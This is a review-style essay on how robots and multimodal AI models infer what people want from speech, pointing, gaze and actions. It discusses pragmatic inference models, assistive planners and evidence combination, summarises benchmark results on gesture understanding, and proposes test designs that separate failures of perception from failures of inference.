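Jeon and colleagues describe their treatment of language as equivalent to the rational speech act model. The two share the same structure, but the speaker in Jeon and colleagues' model, like the guide in the hunting game, cares about what the robot does, not what it believes.

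The same method applies to behaviour that isn't meant to communicate. A robot can infer something about a household's preferences from a tidy row of shoes at the front door, because someone must have lined them up, even if not for the robot's benefit. This way of modelling the user applies the wide version of the shared-competence claim, since it uses one equation to interpret sentences, pushes and tidy shoes. Its accuracy, like that of the rational speech act model, is limited by the list of alternatives it considers.

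### Words and actions as parts of one plan

Jeon and colleagues survey signals largely one at a time. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) models an observer who hears an instruction and then watches people act on it. In the paper's computer game, a human and a robot move around a maze to fetch one of four coloured gems. Each door needs a key of its own colour. Either player can carry keys, but only the human can pick up a gem.

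The model treats the pair as a single agent with one goal g and one plan π for reaching it:

1. For each gem, a planning program works out what the two players should do together.
2. A filter keeps the steps worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key, and drops ordinary movement.
3. A language model, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-3, estimates how likely the human would be to express those steps in the words she actually used.
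4. The observer multiplies this by the probability of each later action under the plan.

In symbols,

P(g | u, a₁, …, a_t) ∝ P(g) · P(u | π_g) · P(a₁ | π_g) · … · P(a_t | π_g)

where u is the instruction, the a's are the players' actions and π_g is the plan for gem g. The model also treats silence as evidence. If a plan requires the robot's help, the human will probably ask for it, so saying nothing makes that plan less likely.

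Ying and colleagues wrote instructions for 20 scenes and showed the scenes to 120 Americans. Half heard the instruction and half saw only the movements. At four or five points in each scene, participants selected every gem they thought the pair might be after. The model's probabilities correlated with their answers at 0.96. With instructions, both the participants and the model identified the right gem sooner, and the later movements resolved what the words had left open. The model describes people's answers very well when there are four possible goals and the words concern keys and doors, but it doesn't explain how people arrive at those answers.

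In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) turned the observer into an assistant called CLIPS. When the human asks for "the red key" and the maze contains several, the assistant compares how well different plans explain both her request and her actions so far. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals it still considers possible. For example, if the two gems she most likely wants are behind the same door, it can fetch the key to that door before it knows which gem she wants.

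An assistant that infers a human's goal while helping her can be misled by its own behaviour. If the assistant has stood still so far, an outside observer could reasonably infer that the pair's plan doesn't require it to act. If the assistant draws the same inference, it will conclude that nobody needs its help and keep standing still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore update the assistant's beliefs only on what the human says and does, and treat the assistant's own actions as interventions that provide no evidence about her goal.

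They tested CLIPS in the maze and in a simulated household, where a person might put three plates on the table and say, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The plates indicate how many she needs. CLIPS identified goals more accurately and gave more useful help than three alternatives: a system that followed instructions literally, one that considered only actions, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. CLIPS's judgements also closely matched those of human raters. The comparisons with single-channel systems remain useful because they show how much each channel adds. GPT-4V has long been out of date, so we can infer little about newer models from its poor results.

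Planning for the pair should also let CLIPS interpret the ambiguous word "circle" in the game by Yun and colleagues, without any special rule of language. But its model of speech is simpler. It assumes that the human speaks with a fixed probability at each step and mentions a random selection of the important actions, so it can't learn from her silence or from which actions she mentions.

Engineers built the planner and the language model separately in both systems, so neither has a unified architecture. The two components are connected by a shared set of hypotheses about the person's goal and plan. Both systems show that a designer can act on the conclusion about the user without accepting the conclusion about architecture.

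### When two signals are really one

An agent that uses the same set of hypotheses to interpret words and behaviour can still combine the evidence incorrectly. Suppose a diner wants either the wine or the vinegar, and a robot considers both equally likely. She points at the wine and says "the green bottle". Each signal alone would favour the wine by 4 to 1. The robot's confidence after both signals should depend on why each one is imperfect.

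If the diner always picks out the right bottle, but the robot misreads her pointing and mishears her words each one time in five, the two errors are unrelated. The robot can multiply the two odds of 4 to 1 and get 16 to 1. If instead the robot perceives everything perfectly, but the diner mixes up the bottles one time in five, her pointing and her words will both reflect the same mistake. Once the robot has seen her point, it can predict what she will say, so her words add no information and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

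| Source of error | Odds from either signal alone | Odds from both | Probability that she wants the wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot misreads each signal one time in five | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| She picks the wrong bottle one time in ten, and the robot misreads each signal one time in eight | 4 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 | 0.88 |
| She picks the wrong bottle one time in five | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

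The general rule is

odds after both = prior odds × [P(point | wine) / P(point | vinegar)] × [P(words | point, wine) / P(words | point, vinegar)]

The last fraction equals 4 only if the words don't depend on the pointing gesture once the goal is fixed. Whether they do affects what the robot should do. If fetching the wrong bottle is ten times as bad as asking a question, the robot should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds one in ten, so it should fetch the wine at 0.94 but ask at 0.80. The error from wrongly treating signals as independent also grows with the number of signals. If the diner looks at the bottle too, and her glance counts for another 4 to 1, a robot that multiplies the ratios will reach 64 to 1, even though all three signals may reflect a single choice.

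Signals can depend on each other in other ways too. If the diner points at the wine and says "not that one", the gesture alone favours the wine and the words alone favour neither bottle, but together they clearly favour the vinegar. Adding up separate interpretations of the gesture and the words could not produce this result.

Jeon and colleagues initially combine signals by multiplying, as in the first row of the table. They accept that this is reasonable when a designer asks for one kind of feedback at a time, such as demonstrations first and corrections later. Multiplying fails when the person can choose between kinds of feedback, because her choice is also informative. For example, if she switches a robot off when she could have nudged it onto a better path, she has rejected every available nudge.

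One test used a simulated grid containing lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava. A robot that considered why she hadn't corrected it could be more confident that she wanted to avoid lava. In another layout, a safe correction was available and she used it, which implied that she cared about reaching the goal. In both layouts, a robot that considered her choice of feedback learned more than a robot that interpreted only the feedback itself. But if she picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that read meaning into her choice drew badly wrong conclusions.

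The extra inference also applies only to behaviour that the person means as communication. Someone who lines up their shoes is not normally doing so instead of writing the robot a note. The agent must therefore decide whether the behaviour is meant as a message before it can decide whether two signals are related in this way.

### Mistaking ordinary action for teaching

An agent can read a message into behaviour that carried none, or miss a message that somebody meant it to notice. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) investigated which mistake does more harm. They call a person literal if she simply pursues her goal, and pedagogic if she chooses actions that will teach the robot what the goal is. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is pedagogic.

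Suppose a robot thinks walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and the grass and the pavement are equally good routes. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. The robot then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it gives a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3 to grass being allowed. If it assumes she is pedagogic, it gives a probability of 0. A robot that wrongly assumes she is teaching therefore becomes certain of a rule she wasn't trying to convey, while one that wrongly assumes she is just walking only learns less than it could have.

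Milli and Dragan prove a ranking for any game in which person and robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, the pairs are

1. pedagogic robot and pedagogic person;
2. literal robot and pedagogic person;
3. literal robot and literal person;
4. pedagogic robot and literal person.

The proof takes three steps. First, a pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. Second, a pedagogic person adapts to a literal robot in a way that does no harm, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot. Third, a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so that pair ranks ahead of a literal person with a pedagogic robot.

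They conclude that the literal assumption is safer, but the ranking alone supports this only for a designer who cares about the worst case. For example, the pedagogic robot could score 0.95 or 0.50, depending on whether the user teaches, and the literal robot 0.60 or 0.55. These scores fit the ranking, yet if half of all users teach, the pedagogic robot averages 0.725 and the literal robot 0.575. Designers need to know how large the gaps are with real people.

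Milli and Dragan reused demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected for *Showing versus Doing*. Sixty people moved through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose them two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some people earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration and that they would also earn the learner's points. These teachers behaved differently, for example by looping back over safe tiles. Milli and Dragan then gave the demonstrations to the two robots, which had to guess the rules.

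As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were just acting than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with people who were teaching, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. When simulated teachers behaved exactly as the pedagogic robot's model predicted, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one.

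This is partly because people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the people told to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified. Giving the pedagogic robot a more realistic model, in which people mix teaching with ordinary action, didn't help.

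A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can be worse at inferring their goals. In an example from Milli and Dragan, two people have different goals, and each sometimes does something only she would do and sometimes something either might do. The distinctive behaviour identifies the goal under any sensible model, so the robot needs a model that predicts the ambiguous behaviour accurately. A model that predicts the distinctive behaviour very well and the ambiguous behaviour slightly badly can therefore score higher on prediction but lower on inferring goals.

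Other evidence favours the pedagogic assumption. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) had people prepare recipes with a robot. Participants succeeded more often when the robot assumed they were cooperating with it than when it used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and they generally preferred working with the robot that assumed cooperation. One participant said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, whichever robot she was working with. People who work alongside a robot may signal more consistently than people who record a demonstration for a stranger, and choosing ingredients gives them a simple way to signal. The results suggest designers should assume teaching only where they have seen users teach, and otherwise let a possible signal raise the robot's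 confidence only a little.

### When telling works better than showing

The agent also has to decide how much to trust words and how much to trust behaviour. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), Sumers and colleagues compared teachers who demonstrated a task with teachers who explained it in a chat, and varied how much of the teacher's view the learner shared. Demonstrators behaved similarly regardless, but teachers who chatted used very different language depending on what the learner could see. Demonstration was more robust, but language conveyed more precise information when it succeeded.

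Precise language could leave out useful information. Many teachers who shared a full view with the learner immediately named the most valuable objects, pink circles, but mentioned only later or not at all that triangles were worthless. A learner who had watched someone walk past the triangles might have picked this up. Sumers and colleagues also note that the two methods put the burden on different people. A demonstrator only has to do the task well, and the learner has to work out why she did it that way. Someone who explains has to work out what the learner doesn't know and put it in words he will understand.

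The coloured tiles illustrate the advantage of language. "Only purple is dangerous" identifies one of the eight possible sets of rules. A demonstration can do the same if the teacher crosses the other two colours and conspicuously avoids purple, but it can't show anything about purple if there is no purple tile near her route. However, the sentence is useless to a robot whose camera doesn't distinguish colours.

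*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern in simulations with artificial teachers and learners. Demonstration worked better for easy tasks, but language became relatively more effective as the tasks got harder. Language was also less affected when the teacher was less competent. An agent should therefore adjust how much weight it gives words and actions. It should rely more on words when it shares the speaker's view and the task has many rules, and more on behaviour when it has reason to doubt that a description means the same thing to both of them.

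Jeon and colleagues similarly found that a simulated robot allowed to choose its own questions learned fastest by first asking for demonstrations, when it had almost no information, and then asking which of two specific movements the person preferred.

### Whether large models need an explicit model of the speaker

Many engineers would object that a large model trained on enough examples of people talking, pointing and acting could learn how the signals fit together without anybody writing down goals, option sets or equations. The explicit systems also look more fragile. CLIPS chooses among a handful of goals that its designers listed in advance, and it already relies on a language model to interpret ordinary English. The hand-built model of teaching in Milli and Dragan's study came from good cognitive science and fitted the data fairly well, but using it did not improve a robot's performance.

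This is a strong objection to the claim that designers must write the model of the user by hand, but a weaker one to the claim that the agent needs such a model in some form. A network that has learned to treat a pointing gesture and a phrase as one choice, and to discount someone's turning when a loud noise explains it, has learned to model people as planners, wherever that knowledge is in its weights.

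Whether training will produce this depends on the data. Fried and colleagues argued in 2022 that language models had little direct access to most of the context that gives an utterance its meaning, because they learned from text that records the situation incompletely. Models that take in images and video have narrowed this gap, but the recordings seldom include what each person wanted. Without that information, a model can learn which words tend to accompany which gestures and still not learn how much the gestures add to the words. Training also rewards a system for predicting what people do or say next. As in Milli and Dragan's example of the two models, better prediction doesn't guarantee better judgement about what people want until the predictions are nearly perfect.

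Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, tested on a small scale whether an explicit model of the speaker helps a network learn. Their networks learned words for colours and shapes by guessing which of several pictures a simulated speaker meant. Some speakers left out any word that a clever listener could do without. After learning from these terse speakers, networks with a built-in model of the speaker chose the right picture 83.2 per cent of the time, compared with 79.1 per cent for networks without one. Both scores were higher after learning from more explicit speakers, at 84.8 and 80.7 per cent.

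The built-in model thus added about four percentage points with either kind of speaker. But the networks were small, with a vocabulary of eleven words, and Naszádi and colleagues acknowledge that their method of considering every possible utterance becomes impractical with larger vocabularies. The experiment shows that a built-in model of why people choose their words can make up for some missing data, but it can't show whether the advantage remains when data are plentiful.

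Engineers can settle much of this by testing behaviour, without agreeing on how the system works internally. They could give an assistant the diner's pointing gesture and phrase in two versions of the scene, one where poor light and noise make each signal unreliable and one where she has mixed up similar bottles before. A system that accounts for how the signals are related should be more confident after both signals in the dim, noisy version, and more likely to ask a question in the version with the history of mix-ups.

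## Whether present AI systems read gesture as well as text

Most tests of current models measure whether a system can tell which object a person is pointing at, which is simpler than weighing two related signals. This matters for smart glasses. When a wearer points at something and asks "How do I use this?", the model has to work out from the camera image what "this" is.

### Pointing, mime and gestures during speech

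Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, wrote 11,729 questions about pictures taken from the viewpoint of someone pointing at an object. Most come from a simulator, and volunteers wearing smart glasses took the rest in shops, zoos and streets. The questions are about what the object is, what it is for, where it is or what is written on it.

In *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on short videos, some with several pointing gestures in a row. It correctly answered 75.6 per cent of the questions about an object's identity, but only 53.6 per cent of those about the order of the gestures.

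| Test | People | Best general-purpose model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing in pictures (Li and colleagues) | 95.9% | 62.7% (Gemini 3 Flash, late 2025) | 30.2% |
| Pointing in video (Choi and colleagues) | No score in the main comparison | 67.5% (Qwen3-VL-32B, 2025) | 26.2% |
| Mime, multiple choice | 99.6% | 52.3% (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2024) | 25% |
| Mime, in one's own words | 89.5% | 19.8% (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2024) | Not applicable |

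Google and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests, so the gaps may have narrowed. The mime scores are the oldest. They come from *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025), for which Cho, Lin and colleagues recorded actors miming actions such as a basketball shot and turned the recordings into 86 animations. After seeing three worked examples, GPT-4o mini scored 74.4 per cent on the multiple-choice version but only 9.3 per cent when answering in its own words.

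Those models have since been superseded, but the experiment also showed how they reached their answers. They recognised nearly all the same actions in ordinary footage with real props. When Cho and colleagues placed the mime in front of a fitting background, such as a basketball court, Gemini's score when answering in its own words rose from 19.8 to 51.2 per cent. An unsuitable background reduced it to 12.8 per cent. People did about equally well with any background, so the models evidently relied on the scenery, while people relied on the movement.

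Testing whether AI systems can read gestures made during speech is harder, because most of speakers' hand movements depict nothing. Hegde, Prajwal and Zisserman (2026), in *Recognizing Co-Speech Gestures in-the-Wild*, collected online clips of people saying words that often go with a gesture. Annotators found a gesture depicting the word in only about 12 per cent of the clips they checked. Speakers gestured in 68 per cent of the clips for "bye", but in 1 per cent of those for "look". The gesture nearly always began before the word and usually ended after it, so a system that examines only the moment when the word is spoken will miss much of the movement. Hegde and colleagues call general video models "remarkably brittle" at recognising specific gestures, and report that models they trained for the purpose did better.

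A system can match a gesture to a word the speaker has just said without learning anything from the gesture that the words leave out. *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models can get that extra information. Its models had to identify what a speaker was referring to in natural, often ambiguous dialogue. Gestures alone gave them substantial information, and adding gesture to speech helped most where the speech-only model was least certain. But these models were specialised, and according to *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026), researchers have hardly explored how well large general-purpose models can judge what such gestures mean.

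### Goals, beliefs and implied meaning

Some tests combine behaviour with language, as the diner does. In MMToM-QA, which *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) reviews, a model must combine a video of someone's behaviour with a written description of the scene. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes two others. MuMA-ToM shows several people interacting in a home, with questions about their goals, their beliefs and what they believe about each other's goals. MOMENTS uses short films and questions that a model can answer confidently only by combining the video with the text. *CoMMET* (2026) adapts illustrated story tasks from psychology and tests each model over several rounds of questions.

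These tests resemble everyday understanding more than the pointing tests do, but they give each model a single score that combines reading, vision and inference. A model might identify that someone wants the milk because the text states it, without using the visual input that shows her opening the fridge.

For text alone, most of the evidence of weakness concerns older models. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) cites Ruis and colleagues (2022), who found that language models were much worse than people at understanding implicatures. On examples that depended heavily on context, larger models did no better than smaller ones. In 2025, Bambini and Lecce still described language models as pragmatically weak despite their outstanding language skills. They suggested that limited theory of mind may be responsible, citing Hu and colleagues' review of that ability.

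Bambini and Lecce also describe a remedy by Hawkins and colleagues, a probabilistic model that answers a question by considering why someone would ask it. For example, a customer who asks whether a café has tables outside probably wants to sit there, so a helpful waiter would mention it if they were all taken. Bambini and Lecce say the model brings artificial intelligence closer to human performance. Neither the older failures nor this improvement shows how well a 2026 model understands implicatures without such help.

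### Failing to see and failing to infer

Suppose a model scores 85 per cent on a test of implicatures and 60 per cent on a test of gestures. It may be worse at inferring intentions from gestures than from words, or it may infer them equally well but fail to detect where a finger is pointing. Three sets of results suggest that poor perception is a large part of the problem.

Li and colleagues examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. Most often, the model had chosen something next to the finger or ignored the gesture. Less often, it had found the right object but reasoned wrongly about it. In one picture, a wearer points at a white jacket, but the perspective makes her finger appear closer to a brown one, and both models got the question wrong.

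Cho and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash describe each mime before naming the action. About 80 per cent of its failures began with a wrong or partly wrong description of the movement. In about 15 per cent, it described the movement correctly but misinterpreted it. A model's description isn't a perfect guide to what it used to reach its answer, but the difference between the two figures is large.

Choi and colleagues trained a smaller model, InternVL3-8B, on pointing videos, which raised its score for identifying objects from 66.1 to 68.5 per cent. When they also supplied the three-dimensional positions of 21 points on the hand in a form the model could learn to use, the score reached 75.0 per cent. Drawing an arrow from the fingertip instead raised it only to 70.2 per cent. If the model had lacked only the finger's direction, the arrow should have helped more. Perhaps some arrows were inaccurate,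 or the model also had difficulty following an arrow to an object. Interpreting a pointing gesture evidently involves several steps, any of which can fail.

However, the pointing tests measure little besides whether a model can find the object. Once it has, it usually only has to report a property such as the object's colour or use, not why the person pointed. A model with perfect vision could score very well and still be unable to infer whether a diner who points at a bottle wants it or is warning that it is about to fall.

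### A matched test

To separate the two kinds of failure, researchers need to keep the inference constant and change only the medium. *CNSL-bench* (2026), a partial precedent, presents each sign of Chinese National Sign Language as a written description, a picture and a video, and finds current models far below human performance. But signs are words with settled meanings, so the test measures knowledge of a language more than inference from context.

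The scene with two tables would suit the purpose better. The first table holds an A, and the second holds an A and a B. In every version, the model is told that a woman wants one of these objects and has to identify which kind.

| How she picks out the second table | What the model receives | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Her written request for something "from the left-hand table" | Probably B |
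| Point | A silent video in which she points at that table | Probably B |
| Gaze | A silent video in which she looks at that table | Probably B |
| Unintended movement | A silent video in which someone bumps into her and turns her towards that table | A or B |

The unintended movement is meant to detect a model that always chooses the unusual object. Another version could hide the first table from her behind a screen, which should have the same effect. Researchers should use new objects and layouts, because a model may have encountered published versions of the scene in training. They should also test people on the same material, since adults don't always choose B either.

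Each video needs a perception check, such as "Which table is she pointing at?" or "Did she turn by herself?" Researchers should put these questions to the model in a separate session, because they might prompt an inference it would not otherwise make. The results then predict how often it should choose B. Suppose it does so in 80 per cent of the word trials and correctly identifies the table she is pointing at in 70 per cent of the videos. When it mistakes the second table for the first, it should choose A, the only kind of object there. If it draws the same inference from pointing as from words, it should therefore choose B in

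0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

of the pointing trials. A score of 56 per cent would be well below the score for words, but poor vision would fully explain the gap. A score of 35 per cent would suggest a failure of inference, because that is what the model would get if it found the right table in 70 per cent of the videos and then guessed between A and B.

A second check is to replace the video with the sentence "She points at the left-hand table." If the model then does as well as it did with her own words, its difficulty was in interpreting the video. If it still does worse, it infers less from her gesture than from her words, even when the gesture is described in text.

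### Looking for a shared ability inside a model

A model that passes every version might still have learned a separate method for each. Researchers could test this by training it further on many written problems like the one with the tables, then checking whether it interprets silent pointing better. A second copy, trained on the same amount of unrelated text, would show how much of any improvement comes from extra training alone. Scores on the perception checks should not improve, and the model should still draw no conclusion when someone bumps into the woman.

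Researchers have so far found a narrower kind of transfer. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B only on simulated pointing, and its score on real photographs rose from 58.1 to 72.0 per cent, level with Gemini 3 Pro, which had no such training. Its score on new simulated pictures rose more, from 58.3 to 81.4 per cent. Both kinds of picture showed people pointing, so the model may have learned only to follow a finger. Kovač and colleagues built a set of small simulated worlds for training an agent to use pointing in some situations and testing it in others. They argue that such tests are crucial for distinguishing social skill from shortcuts. A test of transfer between text and gesture would be stricter.

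Researchers can also change a network's internal activity as it runs. They could look for a pattern that represents whether the speaker knows about the first table, and then suppress it. If the model has a shared ability, it should lose both the inference from words and the inference from pointing, but still understand the literal sentence and identify the table she is pointing at. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several studies of theory of mind in models that use both text and images, and notes that, as far as its authors know, none examined the models' internal processes.

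The change would have to be very specific, because the design of these models guarantees some overlap in how they process speech and gesture. In the standard design that Choi and colleagues describe, one component converts each video frame into the same kind of input as words, and a language model then processes everything together. Damaging that language model would harm its answers about both speech and gesture, whatever procedure it uses. The model might also turn the gesture into a sentence like "she points left" and reason from that. The narrow version of the shared-competence claim would then be true of the model's inferences, but its understanding of gesture would depend on its ability with language. Michael Tomasello proposes the reverse order for children.

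### Conventions between partners

In all these tests, the model has no previous interaction with the person whose intent it infers, whereas people who work together develop their own shorthand. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how 20 pairs developed such shorthand while building three LEGO towers four times each, in different positions and orientations. The instructor saw a virtual tower and recorded her voice and hand movements. The builder, in another room, heard the recording and saw her hands overlaid on his own workspace through an augmented reality headset. Neither could see the other's face.

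The success rate rose from 74 to 98 per cent between the first round and the last, and the instructions became shorter. Instructors began by describing each tower block by block and usually named the whole shape, such as a "C", only towards the end. In later rounds they gave the name early. Some names were unpredictable, such as "alligator" for the C-shaped tower. In an online study with typed instructions, Maeda and colleagues found that different pairs' vocabularies became less alike as the pairs worked, so a system can't learn every pair's terms in advance.

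Pairs also differed in how they used speech and gesture. When describing where a block should go, eight of the 20 instructors came to rely on vague words such as "here" and a gesture, while four moved towards words alone. Once instructors began naming whole towers, they more often gave a tower's position in both speech and gesture, apparently to emphasise what had changed since the previous round.

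Maeda and colleagues explain these choices by adding a separate cost for gesture to the speaker's utility in the rational speech act model. For one step of the instructions,

U(u, h; t) = βᵢ · log P(t | u, h) − βᵤ · C(u) − βₕ · C(h)

where u is what the instructor says, h is her gesture and t is the step she has in mind. P(t | u, h) is the probability that a literal builder would identify that step, C is the effort of each signal, and the three β values set how much she cares about being understood, the effort of speaking and the effort of gesturing.

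In the first round, the best-fitting weights were 20.3 for speech and 9.2 for gesture. By the last round, the gesture weight had fallen to 3.1 for instructors who came to prefer gestures, and the speech weight had fallen to 6.2 for those who came to prefer words. The simulated choices closely matched the real ones, but Maeda and colleagues had fitted the weights to those same choices, so the match shows only that changing costs could explain the preferences. The literal builder whom the instructor imagines multiplies the evidence from speech and gesture, while the model's pragmatic builder averages it. A gesture that repeats a clear phrase adds nothing to the pragmatic builder's confidence, so the model doesn't show how such repetition would help.

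Maeda and colleagues recommend that an artificial partner learn a user's terms as they arise, start with those terms once both sides know them, adapt to the user's preference for speech or gesture, and convey the same information in both when something has changed. They tested their model only in simulations, not with a person interacting with a machine. They also cite work by Hua and colleagues, who found that vision-language models rarely form conventions with their users.

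To test whether a model can learn such conventions, researchers could show it an instructor's final message with either her own earlier messages or another instructor's. If the model has learned from their shared history, her own messages should help it much more than the other instructor's.

### Understanding a request and acting on it

All the tests with reported scores measure whether a model can answer a question about what it saw or read. An assistant also has to act, and it can understand what someone wants and still do the wrong thing. For example, a robot might correctly conclude that the diner wants the wine but bring the vinegar because its training rewarded fetching the nearest bottle. If the wine had been nearest, the robot would have brought the right bottle whether or not it had understood her.

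Researchers can separate these cases by asking one copy of the system what the diner wants and giving another copy control of the arm, moving the bottles between trials. They need two copies because answering the question first could change what a system does next. If the first copy reliably names the right bottle and the second often brings the wrong one, better training in reading gestures is unlikely to solve the problem. Engineers would need to examine how the system turns its conclusions into actions and what its training rewarded.
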